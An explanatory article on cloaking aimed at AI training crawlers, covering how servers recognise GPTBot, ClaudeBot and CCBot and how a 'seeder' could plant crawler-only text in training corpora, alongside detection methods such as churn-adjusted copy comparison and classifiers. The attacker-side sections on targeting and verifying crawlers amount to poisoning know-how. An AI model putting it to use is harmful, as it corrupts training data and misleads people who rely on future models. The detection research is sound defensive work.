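# Cloaking aimed at AI training crawlers: what search spam teaches about pages that only bots see

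## What cloaking is, and how web pages become training data

Cloaking means serving different content at the same web address depending on who appears to be requesting it, in order to mislead one of the readers. Search spammers have used it for decades against search engine crawlers, the programs that collect pages so that people can find them. Companies that train AI models now use crawlers too, and site owners can use cloaking against those as well.

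*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) documents a case of cloaking in its original form. On 3 May 2011, a Google search for "bethenney frankel twitter" returned, in eighth place, a link whose snippet (the few lines of page text under a search result) contained those words among unrelated ones. The television personality Bethenny Frankel had sold her cocktail line, and people were looking her up. Google's preview of the page showed text and pictures about her, but anyone who clicked from a Windows computer was sent through a chain of redirects to a page selling fake antivirus software. When the researchers followed the same link while identifying themselves as a search crawler, the server sent them to the site's harmless front page. They concluded that the site recognised Google's crawler by its network addresses and served it a page stuffed with popular search words. Visitors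 who only claimed to be a crawler got the front page, presumably to avoid suspicion.

### What happens when a program requests a page

A web address points to a server, a computer that answers requests, and the server's owner can choose what to send back for each one. The request gives the path of the page and normally includes a User-Agent string, a line in which the visiting program identifies itself. It also comes from an IP address, the number to which the server sends its reply. The server has all of this information before it sends any of the page.

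Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina's taxonomy of web spam, published in Davison (2005), *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, includes a sample request for a list of members on a Stanford server. The request's User-Agent string identifies the browser as Internet Explorer 6 on Windows. According to OpenAI, GPTBot, the program it uses to collect training text, sends a similar string: browser-like tokens beginning with "Mozilla/5.0", followed by the name GPTBot and a version number. As Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted, the requesting program can put anything in this string, which is why a server that needs to verify a visitor also checks the IP address.

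Well-behaved crawlers also read a file called robots.txt, in which the site's owner lists who may fetch what. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, standardized the format in 2022. Under the IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, give a sample file that allows Google's crawler everywhere, disallows GPTBot entirely and asks most other crawlers to stay out of one directory. On their own test sites, GPTBot, ClaudeBot (Anthropic's training crawler) and CCBot (the Common Crawl archive's crawler) obeyed such rules, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. Among the popular sites they followed from 2022 to 2024, more than a tenth explicitly disallowed AI crawlers, while a small but growing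 number explicitly allowed them.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a single robots.txt signal that lets site owners opt out of AI training by all participating companies at once. Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposed the signal in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft with no formal standing. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) expects that adoption by companies of this size may still make it a de facto standard. Robots.txt rules help owners keep crawlers out or limit how their text is used, but they don't help a crawler determine whether it receives the same page that people do.

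### Where permitted variation ends

Many honest sites send different pages to different visitors. Google's current spam policies for web search count this as cloaking when a site shows users and search engines different content with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Google's examples include a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations but shows people a page about discount drugs, and a site that inserts text or keywords only when the visitor is a search engine. The second example is closer to what someone might try on a training crawler, since most of the page can stay the same for everyone while the crawler receives extra text.

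Sites may serve different versions of a page to different devices. Wang and colleagues mention a site that has one page for Safari on an iPad and another for Firefox on Windows. A server may also send French text to a French reader and English text to an English one, since this misleads neither. A site with a paywall may let Google's crawler read the whole article, provided the crawler sees what a paying reader would see.

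Pre-rendered pages come closer to the line. Many modern pages arrive almost empty, and JavaScript code then fills them in the visitor's browser. Some crawlers cannot run that code. With a technique called dynamic rendering, the server spots such a crawler, for instance by its User-Agent string, and sends it a finished version of the page. Mechanically this is the same operation as cloaking. Google's *Dynamic rendering as a workaround* accepts it as long as the content is similar, and gives the case of a site with a page about cats for users and a page about dogs for crawlers as one that has crossed over. (Google no longer recommends the technique, because of the extra complexity.)

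Deciding whether two versions of a page are similar enough takes a good deal of judgement. In another paper from the 2005 workshop, Baoning Wu and Davison read by hand a random 100 of the 4,083 pages that their software had flagged for consistently sending crawlers and browsers different material. In 35 cases the difference was acceptable, such as a crawler's copy without adverts. In 33 it had the effect of manipulating search results. They could not decide about the remaining 32, which included sites that sent browsers a login page and crawlers the full text. A mismatch between two copies is therefore a reason to look further, but does not by itself show deception.

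White text on a white background does not count as cloaking, because the server sends everyone the same file. It also aims to give crawlers words that people will not read, but anyone who opens the page's source code can find them. Google's policies treat hidden text as a separate offence.

Google's definition of cloaking fits search better than it fits text meant for a model. Someone who shows extra paragraphs to a training crawler may have no interest in rankings, and human visitors may see an honest page. The extra text misleads the crawler's operator and, later, anyone who relies on the model. Google now also counts attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam, but that wording doesn't cover training corpora in general.

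### Four kinds of crawler

Liu and colleagues divide AI crawlers into three groups by purpose. The table below lists these groups and the older search crawlers.

| Kind | Example | Why it fetches a page |
|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Googlebot (Google) | To index the page so that search results can list it |
| Training crawler | GPTBot (OpenAI) | To collect text that may go into the training of models |
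| AI search crawler | OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | To index the page for ChatGPT's search features |
| On-demand fetcher | ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | To answer a user's question that needs the page now |

Anthropic runs a parallel set: ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' requests.

A page that ChatGPT-User fetches on demand can affect one answer to one person within seconds, but it doesn't change the model. If GPTBot fetches the page, it may have no effect for months and then, if it gets into a training run, influence a model that millions of people use. Showing that a site can fool an on-demand fetcher is therefore only weak evidence that the same site could affect a future model through training.

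In practice, these kinds of crawling overlap. If a site allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, OpenAI may use the results of one crawl for both search and training. A page that a server prepared for OAI-SearchBot could therefore end up in a training corpus, and a server that targets only GPTBot might miss the crawl used for training. Liu and colleagues add that pages fetched on demand could enter training data through stored conversations, if a company trains on its users' chats. They also point out that site owners cannot verify companies' assurances that pages from AI search crawlers stay out of training.

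Google-Extended is a label that site owners can put in robots.txt, although it looks like the name of a training crawler. No crawler identifies itself by that name, so a server can't use it to single out visits. A site that wanted to feed special text to Google's models would presumably have to serve it to a crawler that is also used for other purposes. If that crawler is Googlebot, the site would face Google Search's defences against cloaking.

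The fetchers also differ in how they treat robots.txt. OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates the visit. OpenAI removed its earlier promise of compliance on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Anthropic says that all its robots, including Claude-User, follow robots.txt.

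### From crawl to corpus

A training crawler requests web pages by address and stores the servers' replies in an archive. A sequence of filters, called a curation pipeline, then turns the archive into a training corpus. First, extraction software strips out code, menus and adverts and keeps what it classifies as the main text. Further filters select the wanted languages, discard pages that look like spam or gibberish, and remove duplicates. Developers train the model on what remains, so planted text can affect the model only if it gets through every stage.

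The first step matters most for cloaking. Later filters usually work on the stored copy, which holds only what the server sent to the crawler and not any other version the site showed to people. A quality filter therefore cannot detect that a planted paragraph is missing from the page people see, though it can still reject the paragraph for reading like spam.

Some companies run their own training crawlers, and others, as Liu and colleagues note, rely on third parties such as Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web with CCBot and gives the archive away. Public corpora such as C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all derive from this archive. A page served to CCBot can therefore end up in the corpora of many organisations that never visited the site, whereas a page served to GPTBot goes to OpenAI.

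That makes CCBot the more attractive target, but cloaking it is also easier to expose. Anyone can look up what CCBot received, even years later, whereas replies to GPTBot go into a private store. Liu and colleagues used CCBot's public archive to trace how popular sites had changed their robots.txt files over two years.

### The search spammer's trick in reverse

A manufacturer might want future chatbots to praise its product, or a government might want them to repeat its version of a war. Either would be a seeder, meaning someone who publishes text to shape what future models believe or how they behave. If a seeder publishes openly, rivals, journalists and ordinary visitors can read the text and object to it. Cloaking could let the seeder use crawler-only text instead, which a site sends to crawlers but not to people's browsers. The seeder might not even need their own site. Google warns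 that hackers often cloak the pages they have tampered with so that the site's owner does not notice, and crawler-only text on a respectable site could go unnoticed in the same way.

A search cloaker shows the crawler a page meant to attract search traffic and shows people a scam. A seeder would show the planted text only to the crawler. The antivirus scam of 2011 had to appear in people's browsers to earn money, so any victim could report it. A seeder's human visitors would see an ordinary page and have nothing to report. The copy with the planted text would be in the crawler's archive, among billions of others.

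A seeder, who plants text for a model to train on, also gets slower and less certain feedback than a search spammer. The spammer could look up the target query, see whether the page ranked, and change it if it did not. The seeder has to wait until a company has trained and released a model, and even then may be unable to tell whether the text was in the training data. Whether showing text only to crawlers such as GPTBot or CCBot is worthwhile, and whether the people who build training corpora could detect it, depends first on how reliably a server can identify a crawler's requests.

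## How a server recognises a crawler

A cloaking server has to identify the visitor before choosing what to send. Wang and colleagues divide cloaking into four types by what the server checks. User-agent cloaking checks the name in the request, and IP cloaking checks the address the request came from. Referrer cloaking checks which page's link the visitor followed, and repeat cloaking checks whether the visitor has been to the site before. Spammers later added other tests, such as whether the visitor's software runs JavaScript. They designed all of these to separate search crawlers from potential customers, and some work much better than others on GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot.

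### Names that anyone can send

The User-Agent string is the easiest thing to check, because reputable crawlers put their names in it. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) describes ten cloaking packages that the researchers obtained through underground forums and took apart. The packages cost between $167 and $13,188. They ranged from WordPress add-ons that checked the User-Agent string to heavily modified web servers that combined many signals. The researchers did not know how widely spammers used these packages, but they noticed that the packages had converged on much the same checks.

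Every cloaking package examined searched the visitor's user-agent string for crawlers' names. It looked for fragments such as "google", "bingbot" and "yahoo", and for the general words "crawler" and "spider". This check was crude, because a person reading a page through Google Translate could trigger the same rule as Google's crawler. Only one package made an exception for such readers.

AI crawlers are just as easy to spot by name, since the real ones send strings containing "GPTBot", "ClaudeBot" or "CCBot". But other programs send these strings too. According to *Google Crawl Infra* (Splitt, 2025), a set of slides that Google presented at an IETF meeting, changing the string in an ordinary copy of Chrome takes less than a minute. It therefore takes almost no effort to make a spoofed crawler, which is a program that gives a known crawler's name but does not connect from that crawler's published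 addresses.

Reports from the second half of 2026 show that people send large numbers of requests under false crawler names. GreyNoise, a company that records automated scanning across the internet, tracked six AI crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between 28 July and 23 August. The six names appeared in almost equal numbers of requests, which came from 824 addresses and asked for files where careless site owners leave passwords and access keys. The ClaudeBot string was identical to Anthropic's, but none of the 824 addresses were on the lists that the four companies publish. Thousands of visits under the ClaudeBot name did come from Anthropic's own addresses in the same weeks, so a site's log could easily contain both real and forged visits.

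Another 263,849 of the forged visits carried the name Google-Extended. No Google crawler sends that name, so whoever wrote the software presumably copied it from a list of robots.txt labels without checking what it was.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes similar traffic on honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever attacks them. In one campaign, a single operator used between 43 and 473 forged User-Agent strings per run. The strings mixed GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other AI names with those of outdated browsers, apparently so that one scan would look like many unrelated visitors. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than six million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files, and Cequence Security's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who used the names of 32 AI bots. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec,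 2026) reports that, at one online marketplace, attackers impersonated an AI agent to hide 414,210 visits in which they tried out stolen passwords, while a real agent passed for a desktop browser.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against such traffic, and decoy servers are designed to attract attackers. The figures are good evidence that the name in a log doesn't prove who the visitor is, but they don't show what share of all GPTBot or ClaudeBot visits is fake. GreyNoise published the 824 addresses so that others can repeat its check.

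A seeder who identified crawlers by user-agent name alone would therefore send the planted text to many other visitors using those names. Password thieves would ignore it, but a journalist who set their browser's user agent to "GPTBot" would see it immediately. The antivirus scammers of 2011 avoided this mistake by also checking IP addresses.

### Addresses, once for sale and now published

An IP address is much harder to fake than a name, because the server sends the page to that address, and a visitor who gave a false one would never receive it. A cloaker needs a list of which addresses belong to which crawlers, and compiling one for search crawlers used to take work.

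Four of the ten cloaking packages that Invernizzi and colleagues examined came with a list of crawler addresses. Three of those lists were copies of one sold by a subscription service for $350 a year. The service updated its list twice a day, and when the researchers looked, it held 54,166 addresses, including 21,672 for Bing, 15,069 for Yahoo and 5,398 for Google. Subscribers could also have their sites report every visitor's address and request headers to a central server, which helped the service discover new crawlers.

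The addresses of the researchers' own crawlers never appeared on this list, even though the crawlers visited sites that, as the researchers later learned, relied on it. The researchers thought they might have crawled too little to attract notice, or that the service was not very good at detecting crawlers.

The fourth package had a fixed list covering 51,713,860 addresses, which its author attributed to 122 organisations and individuals. These included 30 security companies, 42 hosting providers and some whole internet service providers. Academic institutions made up about 17 million of the addresses, mainly because the author had blocked MIT's range. The fixed list shared only two blocks of addresses with the subscription list, both Google's. The subscription helped spammers recognise search engines, while the fixed list was for hiding from people who investigate malware and scams.

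Operators of AI crawlers publish their crawlers' IP addresses for free. OpenAI publishes a separate file of addresses for each of its crawlers. Anthropic also publishes a list and says that a visit from any address on it comes from Anthropic. According to Common Crawl's *CCBot*, the non-profit runs its crawler on addresses that it uses for nothing else. It also warns that other crawlers falsely use the CCBot name. In August 2026, the *Crawler directory* maintained by the web analytics company DataFast listed only five small IPv4 blocks for CCBot, 29 addresses in all, and one IPv6 block.

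The operators have good reason to do this, because a site owner who wants to admit GPTBot and turn away its imitators needs a way to tell them apart. But a seeder can get from the same files the information that spammers once paid $350 a year for, and it comes from the operators themselves, the most reliable source. Site owners can also leave recognition to an intermediary. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, assigns detection numbers to GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other AI crawlers in its *Bot reference*, so that its customers can refer to each one directly. These tools are meant for controlling access, but recognising a crawler is the same task whether the site then blocks it or shows it a different page.

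IP addresses are also an imperfect way to recognise a crawler, because operators add and drop them. GreyNoise warns site owners that an outdated list makes a real crawler look like an impostor. A seeder with an old list would serve the ordinary page to some of the crawler's requests, losing some copies of the planted page that might have reached training.

An address also identifies a company more reliably than a purpose. TrustMyIP, an address look-up site, reports that some blocks appear in OpenAI's files for both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. TrustMyIP is a weaker source than OpenAI itself, and the files could change at any time. A server can still use the address to establish that the visitor is OpenAI and the name to indicate which crawler it is, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to mislabel its own programs. But the server cannot tell from these where a page will end up, because OpenAI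 may use one crawl for both search and training.

The biggest gap is that a list contains only known addresses. Wang and colleagues saw fresh addresses as the only clear way for a search engine to detect IP cloaking, but they noted that when a search engine removed a site from its results, the site's owner could infer that one of the recent unfamiliar visitors had been a checker. Someone who builds a training corpus reveals much less, because discarding a page with crawler-only text has no visible effect on the site and gives the seeder no particular reason to go back through the logs.

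### Looking up the name behind an address

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as commoncrawl.org into IP addresses. A reverse DNS lookup returns the name attached to an address. In Common Crawl's example, the lookup for one of CCBot's addresses returns a name ending in crawl.commoncrawl.org.

The name returned for an address proves little on its own, because whoever controls the address can attach a misleading name to it. The server must therefore also look up that name and check that it leads back to the same address. Only Common Crawl can create records under its own domain, so an impostor fails this second check. According to Splitt, Google has supported the same test since about 2005. Google states in its instructions for site owners that the names of its common crawlers' addresses end in googlebot.com.

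Four of the ten cloaking packages did a reverse lookup when a visitor's address was missing from their list. They compared the result with fragments of names belonging to Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other search companies. Some then added matching addresses to their list so that they would recognise later visits from them.

This works only if the crawler's operator has set up the records. Splitt notes that new crawlers often share their addresses with the rest of a company, or with every other customer of a cloud provider, and that their operators rarely control the reverse records. Even Common Crawl's records were incomplete as of November 2024, when its *Frequently Asked Questions* listed CCBot's newer-format block as having no reverse DNS. A crawler can still be recognised without these records. The $350 list included 6,972 addresses that had none, which the service must have identified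 in some other way.

### Why Google's training use has no address or name of its own

A site can verify a crawler by confirming its identity, for instance through its published addresses or reverse DNS. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot are easy to verify this way, and each has a declared connection with training data.

Google's list of common crawlers confirms that Google-Extended is only a robots.txt label and that the company's existing crawlers do the fetching. Google's overview of its crawling adds that it may use the data from one crawl several times. Google can therefore decide to train on a page long after the server has answered the request, and the server cannot tell from the request whether it will.

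A seeder who wanted to be sure of reaching the training data for Gemini, Google's family of models, would therefore have to show the cloaked text to Googlebot as well. The site could then lose its place in search results because of text meant only for a model.

A seeder might get round this by targeting GoogleOther and leaving Googlebot alone. GoogleOther is a general-purpose crawler that Google's product teams may use for jobs such as one-off crawls for research and development. According to Splitt's slides, AI training is one of the uses of Google's shared crawling system, and each team configures how its own crawler identifies itself. But Google doesn't document GoogleOther as the source of Gemini's training data, so the seeder would be taking a risk for an unknown and perhaps negligible share of what the model learns from.

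### Clues from how a visitor behaves

A visitor can hide its name and address, so cloaking software also looks at behaviour. The table shows how many of the six most sophisticated packages that Invernizzi and colleagues took apart had each check. It also gives their estimates of how many cloaked pages depended on some of these checks. The pages came from Google search results for luxury goods and from ads for weight-loss products and mobile apps.

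| Check | Packages, of six | Cloaked search results | Cloaked ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string and IP address | 6 | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Referring page | 6 | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Reverse DNS | 4 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Visitor's country | 4 | no estimate | no estimate |
| JavaScript | 3 | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Words the visitor searched for | 2 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Repeat visit | 2 | no estimate | no estimate |
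| Order of actions | 2 | 10.6% | 18.0% |

**Referring page.** When someone follows a link, the browser often includes the address of the page they came from in a header called Referer (the misspelling is part of the standard). Scammers used this header to target people who had just clicked on a search result, and showed everyone else something harmless. All six packages had this check, but only about one in twenty of the cloaked pages depended on it. The check is easy to defeat, and the researchers did so by having their crawler load a Google search page and click through from there. Two packages also examined the search words inside the header, but that became less useful after 2013, when Google stopped passing on the words typed by logged-in users.

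A missing referring page is weak evidence of a training crawler too. A crawler that works through a queue of addresses doesn't follow a link to the page, and neither does a person who types the address or opens a bookmark. A seeder who treated every such visitor as a crawler would show the planted text to some of the site's most loyal readers.

**Earlier visits.** A server can recognise returning visitors by storing a cookie, a small piece of data, in their browsers or by recording their IP addresses. In the repeat cloaking that Wang and colleagues describe, a first-time visitor sees the scam and a returning one sees a harmless page. This hides the scam from crawlers, which come back regularly, and from victims who return to gather evidence. Two of the packages applied the rule to each address for 24 hours.

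The method fails when many people share one address, or when one visitor has many addresses and deletes its cookies. It also cannot identify a crawler on its first visit. It matters for planted text because it makes an odd result hard to reproduce. If a server shows the text only once to each address, a researcher who reloads the page to take a screenshot will not see it.

A server can include a small JavaScript program in the page and check whether the visitor's software runs it. Simple crawlers do not, unlike people's browsers. Half of the cloaked ads in the 2016 measurements relied on this check, more than on any other.

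Google says its crawlers load pages in full, much as a browser would, so checking whether a visitor runs JavaScript no longer separates them from people. CCBot still collects only the raw page and does not run JavaScript, according to Siteline's *Common Crawl*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their crawler documentation whether GPTBot and ClaudeBot run it. The hosting company Vercel reported in 2024 that they did not, but an operator can change this without telling anyone, so a two-year-old result is a poor guide to what they do now.

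Whether a crawler runs JavaScript matters less for recognising it than for interpreting differences between copies of a page. The server already has GPTBot's name and IP address before any script could run, and a failure to run one would show only that the visitor is some kind of simple program. It matters when comparing copies because CCBot may store an almost empty page from a site that relies on JavaScript but does not cloak.

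Some of the 2016 cloaking packages made visitors click before showing them the real content. The first page set a cookie that expired within minutes, and the next page checked for it. A person clicks straight away, but a crawler tends to queue the link and fetch it later, perhaps from another machine.

Declared AI crawlers also read robots.txt, which is easier to observe. In GreyNoise's data, Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more often than any other, and it made up 12% of the crawler's traffic. The 824 addresses with forged names never requested it. OpenAI may add a marker to the User-Agent string when its crawlers fetch the file, so that site owners can identify those requests in their logs. But real crawlers keep a copy of robots.txt and don't fetch it before every page, so a missing request is meaningful only over several days. An impostor could also imitate this behaviour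 with one extra request.

**Connection fingerprint.** A connection fingerprint summarises how a program puts a request together, such as which headers it includes and in what order. These details vary between programs, so the fingerprint identifies the type of software but not the particular machine. GreyNoise used one to link requests from 824 scattered addresses. Over 90 days, the same fingerprint appeared with more than 1,500 different User-Agent strings, mostly those of ordinary browsers. Anthropic's real crawler had a different fingerprint.

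None of the 2016 packages had an equivalent check. Invernizzi and colleagues knew from academic work that header order, screen size and installed fonts could help identify a visitor, but they saw no reason for sellers to bother while simpler methods worked. Fingerprints also can't distinguish between visitors who use the same software. GreyNoise therefore advises site owners to trust a visitor as ClaudeBot only when its fingerprint matches and the request comes from a published address.

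Fingerprints would be most useful to a cloaker against visitors that are hiding. In a disguised crawl, a crawler's operator makes a fetch look like an ordinary visit, for example by giving Chrome's name and using an unlisted address. A fingerprint could expose the crawl if the request is put together in a way that Chrome never uses. Such a check would take real effort to maintain, and an automated full browser would probably pass it.

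### Signed requests

All these methods infer a crawler's identity from indirect evidence. An IETF working group is drafting a protocol, Web Bot Auth, that would let crawlers prove their identity with a cryptographic signature.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes how a crawler can prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed web address. When the crawler requests a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature, which it sends with the request and a header identifying the signer. The server fetches the public key, which it can store for later visits, and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. Signatures also expire, which limits the usefulness of copying an old one.

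This would solve the problem Splitt raised about new crawlers on shared addresses. A small operator could rent machines from a cloud provider, move between them and still prove who it was. It would also stop forged ClaudeBot requests, like those GreyNoise recorded, from passing as real on sites that checked.

A site that cloaks can use the same proof. Google promises site owners "cryptographic certainty" about a visitor's identity, and a seeder would have it too. The seeder would no longer send crawler-only text to a stranger now using one of the crawler's old addresses, and would still recognise the crawler when it moved to new ones.

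Signatures would help the seeder little with the best-known training crawlers. CCBot already has its own addresses, most of them with reverse DNS, so a careful site can identify it with near certainty today. Signatures would help more with crawlers that share their addresses with other cloud customers, because a server currently has no reliable way to identify those.

The protocol is at an early stage. Google published its instructions for checking signatures on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. So far it signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, which browses and carries out tasks for users and is not a training crawler. Google still recommends that sites also check addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl don't mention signed requests on their crawler pages.

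A signature, published name or published address can confirm that a visitor is a particular crawler, but its absence doesn't rule out the crawler's operator, who can send an unsigned request from an unlisted address. Search scammers had to worry about this, since showing the scam to a disguised checker could get the site removed. A seeder can be more cautious and send the planted text only to verified crawlers. Everyone else, including a disguised checker, gets the ordinary page, so the checker's copy lacks the extra paragraphs stored in the crawler's archive.

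## How comparing copies of a page exposes cloaking

The crawler's stored copy alone cannot show that a page is cloaked, and it may not even look suspicious. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison (2006) point out that a spammer can send the crawler good text copied from CNN or Wikipedia, which will get past a filter that looks for junk. A well-written paragraph from a seeder will get past the same filter.

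One way to detect cloaking is to fetch the page again as a browser and compare the two copies, but two copies of a page that isn't cloaked often differ too. News sites add stories, servers print the time on the page, adverts rotate, and a college's homepage may feature a different professor on every visit. Wu and Davison cite earlier research in which about 20% of pages changed at every visit and about 40% changed within a week. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tried a comparison that made no allowance for such changes. It flagged 7.2% of sites even though both fetches gave the same browser's name.

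### Measuring churn first

Baoning Wu and Davison had proposed a way round this in 2005, which was to measure a page's churn, meaning how much it differs between two fetches by the same visitor. They took 250,000 web addresses at random from a collection built around the top results for 412 search queries. One machine fetched every page under the name of Internet Explorer, and another fetched it under Googlebot's name. A day later both machines did it again. This gave four copies of each page, in the order C1, B1, C2, B2, where C stands for crawler and B for browser. The test then used three of them:

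1. Reduce each copy to a list of the different words in it, counting each word once.
2. Count the words that differ between C1 and C2. The same visitor fetched both, so this number measures churn.
3. Count the words that differ between C1 and B1.
4. Flag the page if the second count is larger than the first.

The rule flagged 23,475 pages. The researchers sorted these into ten groups by how far the crawler–browser difference exceeded the churn, and read 30 pages from each group. About one page in six actually sent crawlers and browsers different material when the excess was five words or fewer, compared with about nine in ten when it was more than 1,280 words. From these samples, they estimated that 7,780 of the flagged pages, or 3% of the data set, used cloaking of some kind.

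The rule was a mediocre automatic detector. At the best cut-off, an excess of 40 words, 58% of the pages it flagged were real cases, and it caught 67% of all real cases. Counting links instead of words raised those figures to 73% and 70%. Timing may have been part of the problem, because C1 and C2 were a day apart, while C1 and B1 were closer together. The churn figure therefore included a day's edits that the other comparison mostly avoided, and on a busy news site those edits could easily involve more words than a cloaked paragraph.

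They used all four copies for a second data set of 47,170 pages, the top 200 Google results for each of 257 popular queries. This time they counted the words that appeared in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, and added the number that appeared in both browser copies but neither crawler copy. This count tends to exclude rotating material, which rarely appears in both of one visitor's copies and neither of the other's.

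A word can still appear by chance in both copies for one visitor and in neither for the other. Wu and Davison give the example of a page that shows one of four pictures at random. If each picture is equally likely at each fetch, there is a 15 in 64 chance, or about 23%, that a picture's file name will fit this pattern. They therefore flagged a page only if more than eight words fit it. At that cut-off, about 90% of the flagged pages were real cases of cloaking, and the rule caught about 88% of the real cases. It flagged 4,083 pages, or 9% of the data set.

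Both percentages include harmless differences. The researchers read 100 of the flagged pages by hand, and only about a third appeared manipulative. Roughly 3% of the results for popular searches were therefore probably deceptive in this way, plus some of the cases the researchers could not decide.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A list of different words ignores their order, so a seeder could write a false claim almost entirely in words the page already uses and barely change the count. Comparing short runs of words avoids this problem.

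A shingle is a fixed number of consecutive words. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues used shingles to find near-duplicates among 30 million documents that the AltaVista search engine collected in 1996. They ignored formatting and capitalization so that a change of layout would not count as a change of text. In their example, "a rose is a rose is a rose" contains three different four-word shingles: "a rose is a" and "rose is a rose", which each occur twice, and "is a rose is".

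If $S(A)$ is the set of different shingles in copy $A$, the Jaccard similarity of two copies is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

The numerator is the number of shingles that both copies contain, and the denominator is the number of distinct shingles in either copy. The distance between the copies is $1-J$, which is 0 when they contain the same shingles and 1 when they have none in common.

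Suppose two crawler copies of a page are 0.08 apart because the adverts have changed. If a browser copy is 0.10 away from both, the excess over churn is only 0.02, which is no reason to suspect the site. If the browser copy is 0.72 away, the excess is 0.64, and the two versions share only about a quarter of their shingles. Rotating adverts don't cause a difference that large on a page whose churn is 0.08, so the page is cloaked unless the site has an honest reason for sending browsers something else.

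Small additions are harder to find. A 600-word page with no churn and no repeated phrases has 596 five-word shingles. If the server adds one 12-word sentence to the middle of the crawler's copy, that copy has 608 shingles, of which 592 also occur in the browser's copy. Together the two copies contain 612 different shingles, so the distance is $1-592/612$, or about 0.03. Nobody would notice a difference that small on a page whose churn is already 0.08 and varies from day to day.

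A single distance for the whole page therefore exposes a substituted page well, but it can easily miss an added sentence, which may be all a seeder wants. The four-copy rule is better at catching added sentences. If the server recognises the crawler each time, the extra sentence will be in both crawler copies and in neither browser copy. It would leave 16 shingles that only the crawler received, however much the adverts moved around.

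### Telling deception from mere difference

Someone still has to decide whether a consistent difference is meant to deceive. Many of the harmless differences Wu and Davison found in 2005 were technical. Servers often put a session identifier, a code that tells one visitor from another, into the links they send to browsers but leave it out of the links they send to crawlers. This helps the search engine, which might otherwise treat the page as changed on every visit. Other servers sent browsers and crawlers different style sheets, or wrote the same links in a different format.

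One page gave crawlers a block of repeated phrases about computer games that browsers never received. Some cases were less clear-cut. For example, a video shop described its page to browsers as information about a film, and to crawlers as a place with great prices, secure ordering and fast shipping.

In their 2006 paper, Wu and Davison tried to automate this judgement. They used the term "semantic cloaking" for differences in meaning that are likely to deceive a search engine's ranking. They built a two-step detector because fetching four copies of every page on the web would take too many resources.

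The first step compares just one crawler copy of a page with one browser copy. It keeps the page for further study if the crawler's copy contains more than three words that the browser's copy lacks, not counting words with digits. Wu and Davison had noticed that spammers are greedy and usually add many more. The second step fetches one more copy as a crawler and one more as a browser, computes 162 features from the four copies and passes them to a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how to separate two groups.

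Some features describe a single copy, such as its number of words or links and whether it contains a form or JavaScript. Others compare two copies fetched under the same name, which captures churn, or two fetched under different names. The best signs of deception were longer keyword lists and longer descriptions in the response headers sent to the crawler. (Headers are lines that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't normally display.) A style sheet and copyright notice that were the same for both visitors were the best signs of innocence.

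The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 1,285 pages they had labelled by hand, 539 of them deceptive. Averaged over five random splits, its precision was 93% (the share of pages it flagged that were deceptive) and its recall was 85% (the share of deceptive pages that it flagged). These figures may be slightly too high because the labelled set included many pages from the same sites, so pages from one site could appear in both the training and test data.

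Wu and Davison then tested the classifier on new material, fetching about 4.4 million pages listed in the dmoz Open Directory, a catalogue of websites. The first step kept 364,993 of them, or about 8%, and the classifier labelled 46,806 of those deceptive. The researchers also read a random sample of 400 of the 364,993 pages and found 52 deceptive ones. On this sample, the classifier's precision was 91.5% and its recall 82.7%, only slightly worse than before.

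From these rates they estimated that 51,786 pages in the directory, slightly more than 1%, used deceptive cloaking. Applying the rate of 52 in 400 directly to the 364,993 candidates is cruder and gives about 47,000. Both figures rest on a few dozen pages, so either could be off by ten thousand or so, but the order of magnitude seems right.

Wu and Davison also tested whether two copies would be enough by retraining the classifier on the 66 features that needed only the first crawler copy and the first browser copy. Recall rose to 90%, but precision fell to 77%, so almost a quarter of the pages it flagged were false positives, compared with about one in twelve with all four copies. The extra copies mainly protect honest sites from being flagged. Someone who only wants to drop doubtful pages from a training corpus might accept the lower precision, since wrongly discarding a page does far less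 harm than publicly accusing its owner.

The classifier would need retraining to detect planted text. A seeder's extra paragraph would probably pass the first step, since it is likely to contain more than three new words. But the strongest features in the second step concern keywords in headers, which a seeder has no reason to use. Retraining would require labeled examples of planted text, and good ones may be hard to find.

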